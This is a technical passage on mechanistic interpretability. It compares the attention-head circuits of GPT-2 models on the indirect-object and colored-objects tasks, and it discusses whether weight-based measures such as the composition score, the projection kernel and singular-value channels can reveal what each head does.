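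The counterfactual prompts keep the list of items unchanged. For IOI, Merullo and colleagues swapped the name of the person giving the drink, and for Colored Objects they asked about a different object. Patching therefore measures how the model selects between the items, not what makes it answer with a name or a colour.

### What the two circuits share

Merullo and colleagues used path patching on both tasks and found heads in the later layers that copy the answer to the output. They call these mover heads. Heads 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15 are mover heads on both tasks, but their order of importance changes. Head 18.5 matters much more on IOI than on Colored Objects, where 15.14 alone supplies 28% of the logit difference.

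| Step | IOI | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repetition | Duplicate token and induction heads find the second "John" | Mostly the same heads find the second "pencil" |
| Direct the mover heads | Inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 turn them away from "John" | Content gatherer heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 turn them towards "blue" |
| Write the answer | Mover heads, plus negative mover head 19.1 | Mostly the same mover heads |

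(The paper gives the third inhibition head as 13.13 in some places and 13.14 in others.)

The IOI and Colored Objects circuits contain 32 distinct heads between them and share 25, an overlap of 78%. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about two heads. Four of the other seven heads, the three inhibition heads and head 19.1, are only in the IOI circuit. The remaining three, the content gatherers, are only in the Colored Objects circuit.

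The exact percentage of overlap depends on the cut-off. Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of patching, the smallest share that included the heads they had described on both tasks. They acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap. The choice of tasks also favoured overlap, since both require choosing from a list. GPT-2 medium's circuit for the greater-than task has 18 components, of which three also appear in the IOI circuit and four in the Colored Objects circuit.

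The overlap shrinks in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task and found that the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 xl. Yet in GPT-2 xl, four of the top ten IOI heads also behave as mover heads on Colored Objects, and a fifth behaves as a negative mover head on both tasks. So a head can do the same thing on two tasks but rank outside the top ten on one because other heads contribute more.

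### Why the inhibition heads don't help

Inhibition heads help on IOI by reducing the mover heads' attention to the wrong name, but on Colored Objects they slightly harmed the answer. When Merullo and colleagues patched the path from these heads to the mover heads' queries, the logit difference rose by 1% to 3%. The heads could have helped by reducing attention to the wrong colours, because the model's only mistake on this task is to choose one of the other two colours.

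These heads attend to the colours in the question and to the answer of the solved example, but they don't attend to the wrong colours more than to the right one. The signal they send to the mover heads therefore doesn't separate the candidates, much as a head that copies both names equally doesn't affect the logit difference in IOI.

Negative mover head 19.1 fails to help on Colored Objects for a different reason. On IOI it has the largest direct effect of any head in the model. It attends to the second "John" and lowers John's logit, so it helps the answer, unlike head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. On Colored Objects it contributes only about 1% of the logit difference, and it puts most of its attention on the first token of the prompt and usually less than 5% on the colours in the question.

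Merullo and colleagues speculate that the inhibition heads run too early in the network. These heads are in layers 12 and 13, while the content gatherers, which supply information about which object the question concerns, are in layers 11 and 12. That information may therefore be incomplete when the inhibition heads run. For example, the output of content gatherer 12.15 can't reach inhibition head 12.3, because the two run in parallel.

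### Forcing the heads to act

To test whether the heads could help, Merullo and colleagues overrode each head's attention at the last token, putting half on each of the two wrong colours, and let the rest of the model run normally.

| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head 19.1 | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

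Changing four heads corrected about seven in eight of the model's errors and introduced no new ones. The inhibition heads also affected later heads as they do on IOI. On average, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% and their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. Their direct contribution to the answer roughly tripled. Among the heads that Merullo and colleagues hadn't altered, those with the largest original effects on the logits tended to gain the most, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

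This is direct evidence of a capacity that the model didn't use on the original prompts. The weights of the inhibition heads and of the mover heads that responded to them were the same before and after. Patching only Colored Objects would have given a researcher no reason to think that the inhibition heads could help the model choose a colour.

The researchers had to know the right answer to decide where the heads should attend, so the accuracy of 93.7% doesn't measure what GPT-2 medium could do by itself. The intervention bypasses the QK matrices, so it shows what the heads can do once they attend to the wrong colours, but not that any text would make them attend there. Merullo and colleagues also don't report forcing the attention of random heads in the same layers, which would have shown how much of the gain depends on these particular heads.

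A later experiment used prompts that better suit the inhibition heads. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, gave GPT-2 small a list of objects, then the same list in a different order with one object missing, and asked for the missing one. Every wrong answer appears twice, as in IOI, and the inhibition heads do attend to the repeated objects. But the model found the missing object only 64% of the time with three objects and did worse with longer lists.

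The researchers then set part of the inhibition heads' output by hand, along three directions taken from the heads' OV matrices. They chose the setting according to the position of the right answer, and accuracy with three objects rose to 86%. With eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly the unaltered model's accuracy with four. So the model uses these heads less well than it could, even on a task that engages them. This intervention relied more on the weights than the Colored Objects one did, but the researchers again had to supply the answer, and they knew which heads to examine from the earlier patching on IOI.

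### How much of this comes from weights?

Merullo and colleagues identified the heads' roles in GPT-2 medium using path patching, attention patterns, and the correlation between attention and output that Wang and colleagues had used on the name movers. They didn't read any of the roles from OV matrices, and unlike Wang and colleagues, they didn't compute a copy score.

Elhelo and Geva later filled part of this gap. The heads that the 2023 paper describes as moving names pass their weight-based test for copying names. But the test didn't cover colours, and a head that copies names may not copy other words. In GPT-2 xl, 71 heads passed for copying names and only 35 for copying words in general. In Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 14 and 1. Colored Objects uses eight colours, so it would be easy to compute each mover head's copy score on those eight words. High scores would link the weights to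 the Colored Objects result as directly as Wang and colleagues linked them to IOI.

One head can also promote different kinds of answer on different prompts. When Merullo and colleagues path-patched GPT-2 medium on prompts such as "The capital of France is", they found seven attention heads that attend to the country and promote its capital. Four of these (16.2, 19.15, 20.6 and 20.12) are mover heads in the other two tasks, where they promote the word they attend to. Their OV matrices may map both "Mary" to "Mary" and "France" to "Paris". Alternatively, the early MLPs may write information about Paris at the position of "France", and the heads then copy it. The patching shows that the heads' values at that position depend on early MLPs, especially the first. This fits both explanations, because reading an OV matrix in terms of vocabulary usually includes the first MLP.

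### Changing the order of the names

The reasons a head matters can change even within IOI. Researchers call the Mary and John sentence an ABBA prompt because its names, including the answer, appear in the order Mary, John, John, Mary. Reversing the first two names gives a BABA prompt. Wang and colleagues averaged over both orders, so their results can't show whether the model handles them differently.

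Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt. They described a circuit by the connections it uses and the direction each connection carries, so two prompts can use the same heads and still have different circuits. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, one for each name order, and the wording of the sentence made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by wording instead.

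Name mover 9.9 is important on both kinds of prompt in GPT-2 small, but very different signals direct its attention. In one BABA prompt, several earlier heads mark the correct name as the second item in a pair. S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the last token, which leads 9.9 to attend to that name. In an ABBA prompt the correct name comes first, so a second-item signal wouldn't work, and the model relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. Head 9.9's copy score is the same on both prompts, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

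Changing the language has a similar effect. Franco and colleagues found that mGPT, a multilingual model, uses many of the same heads but partly different signals for prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language.

### When both names repeat

Inserting "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to" makes Mary occur twice as well, and the rule of discarding repeated names then leaves nothing to output. GPT-2 small still answers "Mary", with about 89% confidence, so the rule can't fully describe what the model does.

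An informal forum experiment from 2026 may help explain why. It compared 128 pairs of prompts in which John and Mary go to a park, named "Mary Park" in one prompt and something neutral, such as "Cedar Park", in the other. The extra "Mary" lowered the logit difference by only 0.23 on average, and the model preferred the correct name about 95% of the time in both versions. The duplicate token heads detected the repetition, directing more than half of their attention from the second "Mary" back to the first. But the S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John", and the name movers to the correct name.

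The comparison is a sound test of the model's answers, though it used only eight templates, so the 128 pairs aren't fully independent. Copying heads can also use the extra "Mary" to raise Mary's logit, which might hide some inhibition. The explanation is less secure than the result because it relies on attention patterns without patching. If it's right, the same heads work on these prompts as on ordinary IOI, but detecting a repeated name isn't enough to suppress that name.

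### Patching results depend on the dataset

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested more systematically whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on another. Their IOI variants included sentences with three people instead of two and sentences with single letters in place of names. For each variant, they ran EAP-IG, the gradient-based approximation to patching, on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of connections as the circuit. They then compared how well this circuit and a second variant's own circuit reproduced the model's answers on the second variant.

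| Model | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 4 | 1 |

In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of IOI variants had interchangeable circuits, but all nine comparisons on repeated sequences, the task that defines induction, worked in both directions. The IOI failures may partly reflect the 5% cut-off, since connections just above it on one variant could fall just below it on another. Rai and colleagues allowed for random variation in the test prompts, but apparently not for how much a circuit would change if they found it again on new prompts of the same kind.

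Their results also show that overlap is a poor predictor of whether two circuits are interchangeable. Across all four tasks they studied, pairs in which each circuit could replace the other shared a median of 54% of their connections, compared with 55% for pairs in which only one could replace the other and 45% for pairs in which neither could. The 78% overlap between IOI and Colored Objects counts heads, not connections, so it can't be compared directly with these figures, and it doesn't by itself show that one circuit could replace the other.

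Averaging over a mixed dataset can hide such differences. Rai and colleagues mixed addition prompts with prompts that ask which object is in which box, and looked for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. This circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with no working circuit. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes. The combined circuit worked on both tasks because it contained connections from the circuits found on each task separately, and only 2% of its connections were in neither. A list of important heads from patching therefore depends on which prompts were averaged, and any single prompt may use only some of those heads. The same may be true of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues found with both name orders mixed together.

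A weight reading doesn't depend on a dataset, so it can't show which texts activate a head. Finding out requires running the model on varied text. *Talking Heads* did this for GPT-2 small's inhibition heads on OpenWebText, and found them most active in lists and elsewhere that a repetition would be wrong. In a comma-separated list, for instance, they attend from a comma to the items already mentioned. If the inhibition heads in GPT-2 medium behave similarly, that might explain why they attend to the colours in Colored Objects even when no colour repeats.

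## Heads that steer other heads

The inhibition heads affect the answer mainly by changing where other heads attend. In GPT-2 small, the four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) change the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to the first "John". Wang and colleagues found that, at the last token of the IOI sentence, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51.

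A copy score doesn't show that a head steers other heads. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo and colleagues ran a strict version of the copying test, in which the attended token must rank first. Name mover 9.9 scored 100% and the inhibition heads scored 0%. The 0% score rules out copying as the inhibition heads' job but doesn't indicate what they do instead.

### The token signal and the position signal

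Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send the name movers two signals that keep them from attending to the first "John". The token signal carries the identity of the repeated name, so the name movers attend less to "John" wherever it occurs. The position signal carries the place where the repeated name first occurred, so they attend less to that place whichever name is there.

In an ordinary IOI sentence the two signals agree. To separate them, Wang and colleagues wrote prompts that change one signal and keep the other the same. They then patched the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads from such a prompt into the original sentence. The table applies this to the Mary and John sentence. A negative logit difference means the model now prefers "John".

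| Prompt that supplies the outputs | Repeated name | Its first place | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John gave | John | Second | 3.55 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob gave | Unrelated | Second | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary gave | Mary | Second | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John gave | John | First | −0.99 |
| Alice and Bob … Alice gave | Unrelated | First | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary gave | Mary | First | −3.16 |

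The position signal affects the model's answer more than the token signal does. In the third row, the token signal wrongly marks Mary as the repeated name, but the model still answers "Mary" because the position signal is right. In the fourth row, the token signal is right but the position signal is wrong, and the model switches to "John".

The two effects nearly add up. Wang and colleagues approximate the logit difference as

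2.31 · p + 0.99 · t,

where p is 1 for the original place and −1 for the other, and t is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. They report an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference. All six measured values are above the formula's, by about 0.28 on average. So a small part of the preference for "Mary" seems to come from elsewhere, whatever these four heads write.

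It is less clear what the position signal consists of. Wang and colleagues also took the outputs from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name. The logit difference stayed at about 3.56. An absolute position, such as "the fourth token", would have pointed the name movers to the wrong place, so the signal must be relative. The longer opening changes neither the distance back to the first "John" nor whether "John" was the first or second name, so the signal could be either.

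If the name movers depend on these signals, repeating "Mary" as well should disrupt them. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the drink. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Repeating "John" a third time instead did no harm, so the extra sentence wasn't the problem. When "Mary" was repeated, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". In the informal experiment with "Mary Park", they mostly kept attending to "John", and the logit difference hardly fell. The two results are consistent, although the sentences also differ in other ways.

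### Induction heads that supply a position

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", not the first, so something must already have written the position of the first into the residual stream at the second. Wang and colleagues path-patched into the S-inhibition heads' values and found four heads that matter. Duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first, and induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to "went", the token after the first.

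Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are correctly labeled as induction heads. On repeated random tokens, both attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's logit. In IOI, this behavior would raise the logit of "went" at the second "John". That doesn't explain how the heads affect the answer, which is a different word and is predicted four tokens later, at "to".

To find out what these heads contribute instead, Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of the induction and duplicate token heads together. When the replacement outputs came from sentences where the repeated name first occurs in the other place, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. It fell by less than 8% as much when the replacements came from sentences with a different name in the same place. So the heads supply the place of the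 earlier name but little about which name it is. The token signal probably comes directly from the second "John", since the S-inhibition heads attend there.

The patch covers both groups at once, so the 88% doesn't measure how much the induction heads contribute alone. There is some evidence that the route isn't unique to GPT-2 small. In Pythia-160M, Merullo and colleagues used path patching to find an inhibition head, 6.6, that acts on a mover head, 9.5. They then found from the weights that an induction head in an earlier layer connects strongly to the inhibition head's values.

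Head 5.5 shows a weakness in comparing lists of heads. Suppose one researcher correctly labels it an induction head from its weights, and another correctly finds by patching that it is important on IOI. The head would count as a match, which would wrongly suggest that the model solves IOI partly by copying the next token.

### Why a vocabulary reading misses position

The vocabulary reading, E · W_OV · U, leaves out position in both its input and its output. GPT-2 adds a position vector from a separate table to each token's embedding, but E contains only the token embeddings. U gives scores only for tokens, and no token stands for "the second name in the sentence". The output of an S-inhibition head only has to fit the QK matrices of the name movers, which it can do well even if it looks like noise when read as vocabulary.

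One could change both ends of the product. Duplicate token head 3.0 can carry the place of the first "John" to the second, S-inhibition head 8.10 can carry it on to the last token, and name mover 9.9 can use it in its query. If p_s and p_t are the position vectors of places s and t, the weights along this route give the table

p_s · W_OV(3.0) · W_OV(8.10) · W_QK(9.9) · p_tᵀ.

Large negative numbers on the diagonal would mean that marking a position makes the name mover attend to it less. Computing this table uses the same idea as multiplying matrices along the route from a previous-token head to an induction head. But the test with longer openings indicates that the signal is relative, so a table of absolute positions would probably have no clear diagonal. Someone reading the weights would have to know which kind of position the model uses before choosing what to multiply, and here that information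 came from patching.

### The projection kernel

Another approach is to skip the vocabulary and measure which heads can pass information to each other. The composition score does this, but Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) argue in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* that it gives too much weight to a few strong directions. Their alternative compares the directions and ignores their strength.

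A head in GPT-2 small can write in only 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and its queries can read from only 64. The projection kernel measures the overlap between the space S that one head writes to and the space S′ that a later head reads from:

PK(S, S′) = Σ cos²θᵢ = ‖Aᵀ · B‖².

The columns of A are 64 perpendicular unit vectors that span S, and the columns of B do the same for S′. The θᵢ are the principal angles: the first is the smallest angle between any direction in S and any direction in S′, the second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The kernel is 0 if the two spaces are perpendicular and 64 if they are identical. For two random spaces it averages 64²/768, or about 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

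To see how the two measures differ, suppose an earlier head writes in two directions, with strengths 10 and 1, and a later head reads from two directions, also with strengths 10 and 1.

| Overlap between the heads | Composition score | Projection kernel (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two strong directions coincide | 0.99 | 1 |
| Each head's strong direction coincides with the other's weak one | 0.14 | 2 |

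The composition score is nearly perfect in the first case, where the heads share only half their directions, and low in the second, where they share all of them. The kernel treats directions evenly but ignores how strongly a head writes, so a high value could describe a channel that carries very little.

Yamagiwa and colleagues computed both measures for every pair of heads in different layers of GPT-2 small. For links into queries, the 20 highest kernel values include those for the links from S-inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6 and to two backup name movers, 10.1 and 10.6. Of the 12 possible links from the four S-inhibition heads to the three name movers, only the one from 8.10 to 9.6 is in the top 20. A random choice of 20 pairs would include at least one of those 12 about 2.5% of the time, so the result is unlikely to be luck.

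They also tested the measures on a larger set of 36 heads, which included heads from the IOI study and others with high scores for induction or attention to the previous token. They ranked all pairs by each measure and used the area under the precision-recall curve to score how well the heads in the top pairs matched this set. A random ranking would score about 0.25, because 36 of the 144 heads are in the set.

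| Measure | Links into queries | Links into keys | Links into values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 |

For queries, the composition score is no better than chance and the kernel is clearly better. The position signal reaches the S-inhibition heads through their values, but for values even the kernel is barely above chance. Only one of the top 20 links into values joins two heads in the set, and it isn't on that route. The kernel's top 30 also leaves out the links from the duplicate token and induction heads to the S-inhibition heads' keys. The kernel did beat the composition score on average in two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B.

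### Channels one direction wide

Merullo and colleagues had a similar problem with the composition score in 2024. Pairs of heads known to interact on IOI didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. Their solution was to split each head into parts with singular value decomposition, as Ahmad and colleagues later did with head 9.6:

W = Σ sₖ · uₖ · vₖᵀ.

Each head's OV matrix in GPT-2 small has 64 such parts, numbered from zero in descending order of strength sₖ, so 8.6.2 is the third strongest part of head 8.6. That part's composition score with name mover 9.9 is five standard deviations above the average for the head's parts. Each of the other inhibition heads also has one part that stands out. Duplicate token head 3.0 has two parts that stand out in its connection to the inhibition heads' values, the kind of link the projection kernel missed.

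They found no such part in the connection from previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5. This is surprising because head 4.11 stands out for all five induction heads in Wang's communication map, which compares whole matrices. A plausible explanation is that an induction head has to match any token in the vocabulary, which takes many directions, while choosing between two places takes only one.

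Merullo and colleagues tested the channels causally by editing the weights. They first set the strength of one part to zero and measured the inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the part with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7% to 14%, although removing the one in head 7.3 had little effect. In a second test, they kept only the part with the highest composition score in each inhibition head, and the inhibition score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. When they kept only the strongest part instead, it fell to 0.04. The strongest parts are therefore not the ones that matter here, which supports the criticism that Yamagiwa and colleagues later made of the composition score.

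In the most informative test, Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the vector that part 8.10.1 writes. The multiple determined whether the name mover, head 9.9, attended less to the first name or to the second, regardless of which name was repeated. Random heads and parts outside the channels had no such effect. Because the inserted vector comes from the weights and contains no information about the sentence, a single number is enough to control which position the name mover attends to less.

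Changes in attention may not change the answer, so they also patched the inhibition channels between pairs of nearly identical IOI sentences. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference on average and switched the model's answer in 35% of cases. Patching a few directions can work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, which is a known risk. Earlier work on this risk had reported −8% and 0% on the same two measures for a baseline direction, and 111.5% and 45.1% for a direction optimised for the task. The directions taken from weights therefore came close to the optimised one without any training on IOI, though the heads were still chosen by patching.

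### Would the weights have revealed the function?

A researcher with only the weights could have worked out part of this. The copy score shows that head 9.6 copies names, and the projection kernel links head 8.10 to 9.6's queries. Together, these results suggest that 8.10 influences which name 9.6 copies.

The weights don't suggest that head 8.10 makes head 9.6 avoid a repeated name. Like the composition score, the kernel ignores sign, so it can't separate attracting attention from repelling it. Splitting the head doesn't help either, because the vector from 8.10.1 can push attention away from either place, depending on its sign and size. Those vary with the sentence, so one has to run the model to see which way attention moves and when.

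Both studies also relied on earlier patching. Merullo and colleagues recovered much of the IOI circuit from weights alone, but they began with a part of head 7.9 they already knew was involved in inhibition. Yamagiwa and colleagues judged their measure by how well it reproduced the known circuit, and state that it doesn't directly identify what a head does.

In one case, Merullo and colleagues started from the weights. They searched for parts of other heads that match the QK matrix of head 9.9, and the strongest match outside the known circuit was in head 8.3. It scored 0% for copying, and removing the matching part lowered the inhibition score by less than 0.01, so it was neither a mover nor an inhibition head. To learn what it did, they had to run the model on ordinary text, where 8.3 often attended to words that could plausibly come next. They then wrote 84 pairs of prompts and found that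 it attends to "pork" much more from "eating" than from "drinking". They suspect that 8.3 directs 9.9 to relevant words, but adding its vector to the residual stream had small and inconsistent effects, so its function remained uncertain.

Head 4.7 was a similar case. The projection kernel identified it as a hub with strong links to many other heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues guessed from this that it relays information from each token's own position, and measuring its attention confirmed that each token attends mostly to itself.

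Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, think that a fixed score is the wrong tool because the directions that matter depend on the input. They split the QK matrix instead of the OV matrix, so the attention score from position i to position j becomes a sum of 64 terms,

Σ (xᵢ · uₖ) · σₖ · (vₖ · xⱼ).

They treat the largest group of terms that adds up to zero or less as noise and keep the rest. For example, if the terms are 6, 3, 1, −2 and −3, the last four add up to −1, so only the 6 remains. In GPT-2 small, 20 or fewer terms usually remain, and often just two or three. They then look for earlier heads that write in the remaining directions.

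This method traces connections between heads on IOI from a single run, without a counterfactual sentence, and the heads it finds generally include those already known to work together. It uses the weights to decide which part of an activation to look at. That makes it a good way to find the channels heads are using, but it doesn't test whether one can read a head's function from its weights before running the model.

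### Is a head the right unit?

Both methods assume that a head is the right unit to label. The results for head 8.10 suggest that a head may be too large, since one of its 64 parts can carry the position signal. Other work from 2026 suggests that a head may also be too small.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into components that each read one direction and write another. They trained the components so that each input needs as few as possible, and so that removing any combination of the others, even one chosen to do the most damage, leaves the output nearly unchanged.

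In the attention layers, the components typically span several heads. A layer's query matrix contains the query weights of all its heads side by side, so one component can write to several of them. Attention to the previous token, for instance, was spread over several heads instead of belonging to one "previous-token head".

If heads share a function in this way, weight readings and patching could agree and still describe the function badly. A copy score measures one head's share of the mechanism, and ablating that head removes the same share. The score and the effect of ablation might both be small even if the whole mechanism is essential. This could be why the five strongest induction heads in GPT-2 medium account for so little of its copying, though nobody has shown that it is.

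There is little evidence for such components in larger models. Cao and colleagues applied Bushnaq and colleagues' method to one weight matrix in each of three models. They then asked a language model to pick the odd one out among five pieces of text, four of which activated the same component. Guessing would score 0.20. Bushnaq and colleagues' method scored 0.37 in GPT-2 small, 0.20 in Gemma-2 2B and 0.22 in Qwen3 8B, while Cao and colleagues' own method scored 0.68, 0.62 and 0.57. Cao and colleagues were testing a rival method, but scores this close to guessing suggest that the components found in the small model may not carry over to larger ones.

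Their own decomposition of GPT-2 small also covers each layer's matrices as a whole, so a component can span several heads. Yet the IOI mechanism they reconstruct follows the known heads quite closely. A component of duplicate token head 3.0 and one of induction head 5.5 are among the strongest inputs to two value components in S-inhibition head 8.6. These value components respond to names and pronouns, and more strongly to repeated ones. Path patching had found the same route into the S-inhibition heads' values in 2022.

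They also removed a query component and a key component of 8.6 from the weights, which greatly reduced its attention to the repeated name. Wang and colleagues had listed the S-inhibition heads' attention patterns among the things they couldn't explain, so this is new information about the circuit. Like the components, the connections between them depend partly on activations. Cao and colleagues calculate each connection by multiplying the alignment between what one component writes and what the next one reads by a measure of how much the two are active together on real text. They also organised the analysis around heads that patching had already identified, which may partly explain why the result matches those heads.

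Unlike a component that spans several heads, each head has its own softmax, so a query component shared by three heads still feeds into three separate attention patterns. The S-inhibition heads would be a good place to test whether the single head or the shared component is the better unit, because 8.6 and 8.10 are in the same layer and do similar work. One could check whether the query component that Cao and colleagues removed from 8.6 also writes to 8.10, then remove it from each head separately and from both together. If most of the effect appears only when it is removed from both, the two heads are better described as one mechanism.
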